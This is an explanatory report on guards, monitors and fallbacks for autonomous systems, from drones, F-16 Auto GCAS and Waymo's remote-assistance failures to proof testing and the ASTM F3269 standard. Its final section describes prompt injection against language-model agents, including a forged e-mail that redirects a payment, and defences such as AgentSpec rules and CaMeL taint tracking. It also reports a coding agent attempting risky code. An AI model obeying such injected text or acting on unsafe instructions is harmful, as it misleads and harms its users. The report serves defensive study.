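Bloomfield and Rushby divide guarded systems into two classes. In an assuredly guarded system, the guard uses no AI or machine learning to perceive the world or to act, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Their example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace called a geofence. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, however badly the AI flies it.

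In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard itself depends on machine learning, usually to perceive its surroundings. A driverless taxi is in this category if its guard has to recognise pedestrians, signs and school buses.

Designers can sometimes move a system into the safer class by changing its job. A driverless shuttle needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own track. Where such a change is impossible, a simple guard can still cover some hazards. For example, radar can trigger the brakes when something solid is ahead, without identifying it. But forward collisions are only one kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against side-on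 collisions at intersections.

One proposed remedy is to use several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. In slow traffic, the guard might use radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it might use longer-range cameras with conventional image processing, and slow the car gently. The car would then also need a reliable way to detect which conditions it is in.

### Is AI a useful check on AI?

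Dai and colleagues call "AI checks AI" a weak safeguard. They are writing about hospitals, where one model might decide which emergency patients to treat first and another might review its decisions. They object that the second model often has the same data and blind spots as the first and doesn't contain the hospital's constraints. They prefer statistical monitoring for drift, with fixed rules for escalation.

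That advice is sound for drift, but it doesn't replace checking individual cases. A cumulative-sum test on a week's decisions won't detect one patient whom the model has wrongly sent to the back of the queue, but a second model that reads the same notes might catch the error.

Some evidence also suggests that combining different detectors helps. Bloomfield and Rushby cite research in which groups of perception systems were more reliable than their individual members. In Römer and colleagues' tests, average balanced accuracy was 67% with the novelty signal alone, 74% with the indecision signal alone and 78% with both. The gain is modest, perhaps partly because both signals depend on the same network to interpret the camera images.

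However, Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can show that two such systems fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates is naive. Some scenes are hard for every system, and new kinds of hard scene keep appearing. Giving the guard its own perception doesn't solve the problem either, because when the two models of the world disagree, the guard's may be the wrong one.

They do see a role for a second AI system in front of a simple, verified guard. Suppose the main software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The simple guard would detect an obstruction at the last moment and brake hard. A second AI system with different perception might have flagged the object earlier and changed lanes. If it doesn't, the simple guard can still brake, so the safety argument doesn't depend on the second AI system.

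Dai and colleagues are therefore right that a second model shouldn't be the only safeguard, but it can still be worth having. Its value depends on what share of the first model's errors it catches. If it catches 95% of errors that testers plant at random but only 40% of the errors the first model actually makes, 40% is the figure to use.

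## What should happen after an alarm?

Most alarms for rare hazards are false, so the first response to an alarm has to cause little disruption. Dai and colleagues propose a graded response. When a signal breaches a hard threshold, the system restricts the set of permitted actions. If the breaches persist, it switches to a conservative policy. If the risk stays high, a person must authorise each action before the system carries it out.

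Suppose a software agent orders stock for a distribution centre. With invented numbers, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Trigger | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Order up to 1,000 units a day |
| Tightened | One breach | Order up to 300 units a day |
| Conservative | Breaches on three days running | Nothing; a simple rule tops stock up to a fixed level |
| Authorised | High risk for a week | Propose orders, which a manager approves or rejects |

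The simple rule in the third stage is called a base-stock policy. If the fixed level is 600 units and the centre has 350 in stock and 150 on the way, it orders 100. Dai and colleagues favour such policies as fallbacks because they are easy to interpret, and also want the system to log the state, trigger, action and reason at every escalation.

A false alarm in the first stage has no effect on a day when the agent would have ordered 250 units. But if the alarm went off because demand had jumped to 500 a day, a cap of 300 soon creates a backlog that grows by 200 units a day. Designers therefore need to test each stage against the emergencies most likely to trigger it.

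These stages suit problems that develop over days. A taxi with a pedestrian three seconds ahead has no time to check whether a breach persists, so it must immediately use its strongest automatic response. In both cases, engineers have to design the response in advance.

### What makes a fallback sound

A sound fallback is reachable from the system's current state, safe in itself, and available in time. The Simplex switch enforces these conditions by allowing an action only if the backup controller could still recover afterwards.

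Suppose a taxi in the left lane of a freeway develops a fault at 25 m/s, and its fallback is to stop on the right shoulder. Changing lanes takes 8 seconds, or 200 metres, and braking gently at 2.5 m/s² takes another 125 metres. If the shoulder ends at a bridge 250 metres ahead, the taxi can't stop before the shoulder runs out. It needs another fallback that doesn't depend on the failed part, such as driving slowly across the bridge.

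Other fallbacks are too slow. A taxi travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 30 metres ahead will stop in 15 metres if it starts braking automatically at 5 m/s² after half a second. If it instead keeps going and asks a person, who replies after eight seconds, it will hit the obstacle five seconds before the reply.

A system that asks for help also needs something safe to do while it waits. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if remote staff don't answer, Aurora's driverless trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre by themselves, such as pulling off the freeway.

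The usual fallback for a road vehicle is to stop, but a stopped car is dangerous in a fast lane or on a railway crossing. It can also hinder emergency responders. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo taxi.

SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the standard should set minimum requirements for this condition. A Level 4 vehicle handles its own failures within its operational design domain, whereas a Level 3 vehicle may need a person to take over. Smith thinks a vehicle arguably belongs in Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not pause.

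An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to end in a landing. Garmin's Autoland lands a small aircraft automatically in an emergency. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* only one recorded real-world activation, which succeeded. One success is weak evidence, since at 95% confidence it rules out only failure rates above 95%.

### Safe driving that cannot finish the job

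A fallback can also keep a vehicle safe while making its task impossible. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. They planted faults in the car's high-level commands. A faulty command might, for example, make the car skip a checkpoint, which is safe but causes the mission to fail.

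They compared several monitors on 108 simulated runs each. The margins of error on the success rates are 8 or 9 percentage points.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-area violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
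| Driving safety and mission rules, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The Simplex result is unsurprising, because that monitor had no information about checkpoints or fuel. The monitor in the third row had the mission rules and intervened about 30 times per run, yet the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor, because the interventions often came too late. Looking further ahead helped up to a point. With the full monitor, the car completed 52% of missions when the monitor looked one step ahead, 72% with four steps and 73% with eight.

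The full monitor still failed in 30 runs. The fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane, activated in all 30 but was not enough. In nine of them, the monitor had detected the mission fault late or not at all. Of the 30 failures, 24 involved a breach of driving safety and 21 happened in dense traffic, so slowing down and staying in lane was not always safe. Tsai and Hariri conclude that most of the remaining failures came from the fallback's limited ability to recover. Their study used a single simulator and the kinds of fault the monitor was built to catch, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere.

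### Auto GCAS and the case for automatic fallback

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, shows how well an automatic fallback can work when it meets all three conditions. The aircraft can perform the system's one manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up, from most positions in flight. Climbing away from the ground is usually safe, and the computer can predict how much height the manoeuvre needs.

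*416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) explains that Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile built from onboard elevation data. The autopilot takes over as soon as the path touches the profile.

In the rescue of 5 May 2016, a person had also noticed the danger. The student's instructor, flying a second F-16, called "recover" over the radio several times, but the student was unconscious and the instructor had no way to control the student's aircraft. Design World's *F-16 autopilot saves unconscious pilot from fatal nosedive* puts the automatic takeover at about 8,700 feet. The student woke to the instructor's voice, was confused for about a second, saw the ground coming and pulled up, but the automatic recovery had already begun.

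The system waits until the last moment so that it doesn't interfere with pilots who are in control. In that dive, the aircraft fell about 8,300 feet in less than ten seconds before the system took over. If it had acted five seconds earlier, it would have taken over roughly 4,000 feet higher, but a system with that much margin would interrupt many ordinary dives and give pilots a reason to switch it off. Waiting also makes the alarm more reliable, because a conscious pilot would almost certainly have pulled up by then. However, it leaves little room to recover if the terrain data or the predicted path is wrong.

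AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the Air Force's official count as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Neither count is dated, so they may differ only because one is newer. The total in August 2016 was four pilots.

These figures count only successes, so they don't show how often the system fails to save an aircraft. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot* reports that all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s have the system. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to install it on two more types of aircraft.

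### Why people are a weak last resort

People can make sense of situations that no designer planned for, which is the main reason to hand them control. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the handover often goes badly. Automation does the routine work and leaves people with the rare, difficult moments, which they get less practice at handling. People are also bad at watching a process where almost nothing happens. The more reliable the system, the less reason they have to pay attention, a problem known as automation complacency.

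Aviation still has this problem. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, describes a warning from an American safety committee for private and other non-airline flying that overreliance on autopilot and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain. Auto GCAS prevents the same type of accident in fighters. In the 2018 Uber crash, the alert came too late for even an attentive operator to respond.

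Robotaxi companies use people differently. Waymo's remote agents wait in a pool until a taxi sends a request, answer it and return to the pool. Because they don't watch any particular car, they avoid long hours of monitoring an uneventful drive, but they begin each request knowing nothing about the situation and usually have only seconds to understand it.

### One wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB, the taxi sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March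 2026.

The taxi's first response was correct, and escalating to a person made the outcome worse. Yet the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) records that all seven companies in a Senate inquiry said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's reply gives the example of a taxi that delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. That taxi can detect the cyclist, which is enough to show that the advice is unsafe. Rejecting unsafe advice is harder when the taxi requested help because it was uncertain.

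Waymo says that its taxis sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed, so a taxi may have a view of its own to weigh against the answer. Suppose it is 90% sure that the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01)/(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

This is far too high a risk to take near children when the alternative is a short wait. A second "No" would lower the risk to about 0.1%, but only if the two agents' mistakes were independent, which is doubtful if they look at the same unclear image. A sensible rule would be to accept "Yes, keep waiting" from one agent but require stronger evidence before driving on.

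### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge in confirmation requests, and the backlog left some taxis waiting and added to the congestion. School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of Waymo taxis stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles.

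An invented example shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose that 500 cars each need an answer after every 5 minutes of driving, and that staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If all the cars were moving, they would send 100 requests a minute. Cars that are waiting send no new requests, so the number of moving cars falls until requests match answers:

moving cars/5 = 40, so moving cars = 200.

The other 300 cars are waiting, for an average of 300/40 = 7.5 minutes each. On an ordinary day, when each car might send one request an hour, the same staff would receive only about eight requests a minute and seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

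Doubling the staff would get 400 cars moving. Limiting each car to one request every 12.5 minutes would get all 500 moving, if the requests arrived evenly. Staffing for the average day fails in a power cut because it is based on cars needing help independently, but one cause can make them all request help at once.

Real queues can be worse than this calculation predicts, because a waiting car can block others. Smith noticed in images of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggests that staff may need to free particular cars first. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may respond to a car that is still blocked. Smith also points out that a local power cut could take down the wireless network, and adding staff would not help then.

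As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service, told its taxis to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending the fleet information about regional power cuts, so that taxis would cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. Waymo is now adjusting the confirmation checks, which dated from its early deployment, to the size of the fleet.

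Asking fewer questions should shorten the queues, but it also removes a human check. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the taxis can manage without that check, though Waymo doesn't say how many of them a person confirmed.

Traffic jams on 4 July 2026 brought further scrutiny, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). That month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for keeping autonomous vehicles clear of emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

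### The Senate inquiry

Senator Edward Markey wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026, asking how often their vehicles need remote help, who provides it and how quickly. All seven refused to say how often. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests reveals little about its taxis' performance, because the taxis resolve the vast majority before an agent answers.

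That is a fair point about driving ability, but the request rate is essential for judging whether the company has enough staff. Waymo told the senator that it has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 taxis. If each request takes an agent 20 seconds, 70 agents can handle 210 a minute. They would fall behind if each taxi sent a request more than about once every 14 minutes. Without the actual request rate, nobody outside the company can tell how close it normally comes to that limit.

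The senator's report also criticises transmission delays, which average between 100 and 300 milliseconds each way. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. These delays matter more for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, than for companies whose staff only give advice. Reading the scene and replying takes much longer than sending the signal, and Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds".

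Another criticism is that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. Their connection has a delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for the American staff. But the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan, so moving all the work to the United States would not have prevented that mistake.

Waymo replied that it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent returns to live work. This may improve the agents' accuracy, but it doesn't change how much a taxi relies on a single answer. Zoox replied that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. In the invented example, withdrawing 300 of the 500 cars before the backlog formed would have kept the same number moving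 and left none waiting in the road.

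## How can one check that monitors and fallbacks will work when they are needed?

If a taxi's planner breaks down, the taxi swerves or stops and somebody notices, but a broken backup controller has no visible effect until the taxi needs it. For example, a wire to the backup brakes might snap in March, when the taxi won't need those brakes until November. For eight months the taxi drives normally and its logs show no fault, even though its safety argument wrongly assumes that the backup works.

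### Proof testing

Like monitors and fallbacks, emergency shutdown valves in chemical plants can go for years without being needed. Plant engineers check the valves by proof testing, under the international safety standard IEC 61508. *Proof testing* (Green, 2016) defines a proof test as a periodic test to detect "dangerous hidden failures" in a safety system.

Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, and engineers test every T hours and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the backup is broken is zero. It grows by about λ every hour and reaches about λT just before the next test, so on average

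probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2.

If λ is 0.00001 per hour, or about one hidden failure in eleven years, yearly testing gives an average probability of 0.00001 × 8,760/2 ≈ 0.044 that the backup will fail when needed. Monthly testing reduces this to about 0.004. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021) lists the bands that engineers use to grade such systems. On this measure, a backup tested yearly meets level 1, the lowest of four, and one tested monthly meets level 2. In a fleet of 3,000 taxis that each need the backup once in ten years, the backup would fail about 13 times a year with yearly tests and about once a year with monthly tests.

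### What a proof test cannot find

The formula assumes a perfect test. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, this means the test reproduces the conditions of a real emergency, reveals every hidden failure and causes no new ones. The repair must also leave the equipment as good as new.

Real tests are often incomplete. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which would be destroyed by a test. Other tests would expose workers to high pressure or toxic material. Fully closing a shutdown valve often means stopping the plant, so engineers may close it by only 15% or 20%. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close all the way.

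If the test finds a share c of the hidden failures, and the others remain until an overhaul every T₀ hours, the average becomes

cλT/2 + (1 − c)λT₀/2.

With monthly tests that find 80% of failures and an overhaul every ten years, this is 0.003 + 0.088, or about 0.09. That is twice the figure for a perfect test once a year, and testing every week would barely reduce it. A taxi that taps its backup brakes in the depot each morning is also running a partial test, which would find the broken wire but not brakes too weak to stop the taxi from 25 m/s in the rain.

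A second backup helps less when some failures disable both backups at once. With perfect yearly tests and independent failures, both would be broken about 0.3% of the time. If 10% of failures are shared, that rises to about 0.65%, and the shared failures account for two-thirds of it.

Proof testing also does little to reveal design mistakes. Bell and Main (2012), in *Proof Testing … the Challenges*, treat it as a check for random hardware failures. A badly chosen alarm threshold is present in every taxi from the first day, and a taxi with that threshold will still pass its monthly test if its hardware works.

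### Planting faults

Fault injection is a better way to look for design mistakes. Engineers break something on purpose, for instance by freezing a camera image or delaying a command, and record whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether the fallback works.

There are usually far too many possible faults to test them all. In *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, Neogi, Young and Dill describe how a NASA team tested software that chooses emergency manoeuvres for a drone. The team identified more than 90,000 possible test cases, of which 472 were relevant failures, and removing duplicates left 92. The team ran all 92 using flight logs and a simulator, corrected the design errors the tests exposed, and ran them all again.

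The choice of faults strongly affects the test result. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested monitors for software agents whose tools return wrong answers without an error message. The monitor detected only about 46% of the faults in a set that was based on real incidents and written without using the monitor's own categories. It did well when a single value was plainly wrong but badly when the error was inside plausible text. The timing of a fault also matters. Tsai and Hariri planted faults near checkpoints, restricted areas and points where fuel was tight, to see whether the monitor reacted while the car could still recover.

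A planted fault doesn't always create a danger. *EAST* (2026) reports 1,600 simulated runs of AI-controlled machines with planted faults. In 699 runs the machine broke a safety requirement, and in 531 it faced the intended danger without breaking one. In the other 370 runs the machine broke no requirement but never faced the intended danger, so these runs are weak evidence of how it copes with danger. Counting them as passes would raise the pass rate from 43% to 56%.

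### Proving that the switch works

In the 2024 paper *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, NASA researchers Slagel, White and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove that a system with a Simplex switch never breaks its safety rule if three statements are true. The statements involve a switch condition, which the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, and a handover condition, such as "there is still room to turn".

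- At the start, the system obeys the safety rule, and either the switch condition or the handover condition holds.
- While the primary controller is in charge, the system obeys the rule, and whenever the switch condition fails, the handover condition holds.
- From any state that meets the handover condition, the backup controller keeps the system within the rule for as long as it runs.

One of their examples is a fixed-wing drone that must stay inside a circular area. Any software may fly it in an inner circle. In the ring outside that circle, the backup turns the drone to face the centre and flies it straight back. With invented numbers, suppose the drone flies at up to 20 m/s and turns with a radius of up to 50 metres, and the monitor checks its position every half second. The drone can travel 10 metres past the inner circle before the monitor reacts. The researchers add two turning radii,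 or 100 metres, for the turn, so the ring must be 110 metres wide. If the monitor checks only every two seconds, the ring must be 140 metres wide, and the proof no longer covers a 110-metre ring.

The inner circle also has a minimum size. If it is too small, the drone's turning circle could enclose the centre, and the drone would never point towards it. In another example, where one drone follows another, the researchers found while working on the proof that they had to limit the time between checks. An engineer might easily have missed either condition in simulation.

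The proof holds for any primary controller that respects the speed limit. It also assumes that the monitor knows the drone's position, that checks are never late and that the backup turns exactly as the equations predict, though the equations do not include wind. Slagel and colleagues do not address the difficulties of using the method in an industrial system, so engineers still have to show that a real drone meets these assumptions.

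### What the aviation standard requires

The main standard for this architecture is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it mainly for drones with software too complex to certify in the usual way. The standard divides the guard into four components.

| Component | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check that data are valid and consistent with one another; report their accuracy and delay |
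| Safety monitor | Watch continuously; detect behaviour that will lead out of the safe state; select one source of commands at a time; rank the fallbacks if there are several |
| Switch | Take instructions only from the safety monitor; always pass on commands from exactly one source |
| Recovery function (the fallback) | Use only checked data; have commands ready when selected; keep the system within its limits |

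Designers must also work out where the guard is effective, meaning where both a monitor and a suitable fallback work. If a taxi's monitor works on every road but its fallback needs a hard shoulder, the guard is effective only on roads with a hard shoulder. The standard forbids using the system where the guard is not effective.

Designers must measure every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) marks its changes from the 2017 edition, which divided this time into input, decision and recovery delays. For a taxi at 20 m/s, these might be 0.1 seconds to process the sensor data, 0.1 to decide and switch, and 0.3 for the brakes to respond. The taxi travels 10 metres in that half second and needs another 40 to stop, so the alarm has to come at least 50 metres before the obstacle.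 Engineers should use the longest delays rather than the averages, and measure them while injecting faults, because the fault that triggers the alarm may also slow the computer.

Designers "shall" ensure that failures of the guard's own components are detected and handled, but some of the most relevant points are only recommendations ("should"). These include having the fallback inform the monitor when it can't work, keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate, and preventing rapid switching. None of the requirements sets an interval for testing the fallback in service, so an operator has to add proof testing.

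Neogi and colleagues set out five conditions for relying on a monitor:

- Engineers can state the safety property clearly.
- The monitor is independent of the system it watches and interferes with it as little as possible.
- Engineers can demonstrate that it monitors the property correctly.
- They can assure the monitor and its architecture by conventional means, to the level that the property requires.
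- The monitor has a higher assurance level than the system it watches.

They add that a monitor is only effective if an equally well-assured response can bring the system back to safety.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to draft the standard, say in *ASTM F3269* that a guard should have the same assurance level as the function it protects. This is compatible with the fifth condition because they mean the level that the function's job requires, not the level its software has reached. If an autopilot's failure could destroy an aircraft, its job requires the highest level. A neural network can't currently reach that level by conventional means, so a guard that does reach it satisfies both rules.

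ASTM presents a good guard as an alternative to conventional assurance of the complex software, but *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations from NASA, says developers must still meet their usual obligations for that software. The probability of failure on demand supports Brat and Pai's position, because a fallback that can fail each time it is needed will fail more often if the software relies on it more.

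### Shadow operation and flight trials

In shadow operation, the monitor runs on the real vehicle and records what it would have done, but cannot act. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes how NASA tested a safety system this way on an eight-rotor drone. On 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the system had no connection to the autopilot, and engineers compared its recorded commands with the ones they expected. On another 54 flights, up to October 2023, the system could make the drone hover, fly to a landing point or land at once, and a pilot could disconnect it at any time.

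The drone flew over an empty range with virtual buildings and crowds. On one flight it was too close to a building and above a dense crowd at the same time. The correct response to the first hazard was to hover, and to the second, to land immediately. The system landed, as its designers intended. Ancel and colleagues conclude that the virtual hazards gave good verification but not full validation. The flights showed that the software followed its design, but couldn't establish that the design would protect real people.

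The trials left two important gaps. One function rejects commands that the autopilot can't safely carry out, but no such command arose in flight, so this function has only laboratory evidence behind it. Every emergency manoeuvre also relied on the same commercial autopilot that the system was guarding. Ancel and colleagues write that a full version would need an independent controller in case the autopilot lost control of the drone. The number of flights is also small. Even 54 flawless flights would leave a 95% upper bound of about 5.6% on the failure rate per flight.

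Shadow operation shows how often a monitor would intervene, but not what would happen if it did. If a self-driving taxi's monitor only records that it would have braked, the driver behind never has to react. Developers therefore also need trials in which the fallback acts, starting where a mistake would do little harm.

### Drills for people

The ASTM standard allows a person to act as the recovery function, but it also defines that function as assured, meaning supported by sufficient evidence. In the standard's example of ground collision avoidance, the pilot is the unassured part, because a licence doesn't address every way people fail. Nagarajan and colleagues describe another of the standard's examples, in which the pilot is the second backup for a machine-learning autopilot. Both roles are reasonable, but when the pilot is a backup, the operator needs evidence of how well people perform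 that role.

Drills can provide evidence that monitors and fallbacks will work when they are needed. A robotaxi company could mix recorded scenes with known answers, such as a school bus in low sun, into its remote agents' ordinary work. If the agents answer 300 of these test requests without a mistake, the 95% upper confidence bound on their error rate is 1%. The test requests have to look like real ones, or the agents may take more care over them.

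An overload drill tests the whole team. In the earlier example with 500 cars, staff could answer 40 requests a minute and normally received about eight. In a power cut like San Francisco's, the cars would start by sending 100 a minute. Staff could easily handle a drill with 20 a minute, but it wouldn't show how they would cope with such a power cut. The drill should reproduce the full surge and measure waiting times, errors and how soon supervisors withdraw cars. A separate drill should cut the wireless network, since the cars then have to manage without any staff.

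### Can a fallback do more harm than good?

A monitor can itself go wrong, for example by triggering the brakes when there is no danger. Brat and Pai want engineers to identify the hazards that a monitor adds and include them in the safety analysis of the whole system.

Suppose a monitor detects every real hazard, and the fallback fails on 4.4% of demands. Suppose the monitor also intervenes needlessly once every 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these interventions causes a crash. Needless interventions would then cause an average of one crash per million hours, however good the planner is.

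| Crashes without the fallback, per million hours | Crashes it fails to prevent | Crashes it causes | Total with the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 1.04 |

The fallback prevents nearly all the crashes when the planner is poor, but makes matters slightly worse when the planner is very good. Engineers who improve the planner therefore also have to reduce needless interventions. Brat and Pai accept that a higher rate of false alarms may be tolerable where failure would be more serious. For example, it may be worth accepting several minor rear-end collisions to prevent one death.

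The simplest way to measure needless interventions is to run the system with no planted fault. *EAST* includes 1,600 such runs, and none produced a false report of a safety failure, so the 95% upper bound on the false-report rate is about 0.2% per run. Shadow operation gives a rate under real conditions, and replaying real interventions in simulation can show which ones prevented a crash.

Testers can also run each test twice, with and without the guard, and count the cases in which only the guarded system failed. *Outcome Monitors* reports such cases even though its monitor could only give warnings. Some agents overreacted to warnings that were correct but irrelevant to the task. The tests that showed a benefit contained more faults than normal use would.

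## Do the three principles work for software agents built on language models?

A software agent built on a language model acts by calling tools. The model writes a command, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. An agent that looks after someone's inbox, for example, might call tools to read messages, file documents and pay invoices.

The taxi's safe set came from equations for braking. No equations describe the consequences of sending an e-mail, so nobody can calculate how close an agent is to doing harm. An agent's possible actions are also open-ended, because an agent that can run code can do almost anything a computer can.

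Harm is also harder to define. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The transfer is fine if the money goes to the user's son Bob but a mistake if it goes to a new colleague called Bob, even though the two commands look almost the same.

Finally, a language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text. If an e-mail contains the sentence "forward all invoices to this address", the model may follow it as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A misleading road sign doesn't pose the same risk to a taxi, because it can't change the taxi's destination.

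### Enforcing rules outside the model

A rule such as "never pay strangers" is an invariant only if the software that carries out the model's commands enforces it, acting as a safety filter. Putting the rule in the prompt is not enough because, as Dai and colleagues write, "prompts are not enforceable constraints".

The simplest rules are permissions. An agent without a payment tool can't make payments, whatever it reads. If it needs the tool, its owner can ask the bank to cap payments at $200 a day, which also caps the daily loss. Limits on computing costs work similarly against the attacks that *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) addresses, which make an agent use up its resources.

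Permissions are crude, however, because an agent allowed to send e-mail can send the wrong e-mail. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected instruction could get sensitive data out in a plausible-looking message. Finer rules therefore apply to the details of each tool call.

AgentSpec is a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For Bob's $100, they are:

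- Trigger: the agent is about to transfer money.
- Condition: the recipient is not a verified family member.
- Response: ask the user to confirm.

Other possible responses are to stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the model re-examine its plan. Re-examination is the weakest of these because it returns the decision to the model, which the rule was meant to constrain.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent refused many of them but tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers report a success rate of over 90%, which fits these counts if we exclude two categories, totalling 58 programs, in which the code turned out not to contain the flaw the agent had been asked for. The rules then flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Most of the remaining misses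 were side-channel vulnerabilities, a category in which the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let those run.

Another test used an agent that controls a robot arm. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with rules it completed none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, people had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result shows that software can enforce a good rule but doesn't show that anyone will think of the right rule in time. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, given some examples, they caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the robot's hazardous plans.

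### An agent that may not pay an account found in an e-mail

AgentSpec's transfer rule depends on who the recipient is. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, enforces rules that can also depend on where the agent got the recipient's details. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

CaMeL divides the job between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request but no outside text, and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads e-mails and other outside text, but has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or a sum of money. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the rules.

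A rule for payments might be

always (send money → neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted),

where a tainted value is one that comes from an untrusted source or that the program derived from one.

Suppose the user writes, "Pay Anna $80 for the repair. Her account number is in her last e-mail." An attacker has forged that e-mail and put in a different account number.

| Step in the program | Result | Label |
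|---|---|---|
| Find Anna's last e-mail | The forged message | Tainted |
| Have the quarantined model extract the account number | The attacker's account | Tainted |
| Take the amount from the user's request | $80 | Trusted |
| Send $80 to the account | Blocked | The recipient is tainted |

The rule works even if nobody notices the forgery. An attacker can't get around it by wording the e-mail more cleverly, because the label depends on where the text came from, not on what it says. But the rule also blocks the payment when the e-mail really is from Anna. To pay her, the agent has to find her account number in a trusted source, such as the user's address book, or ask the user to type it in.

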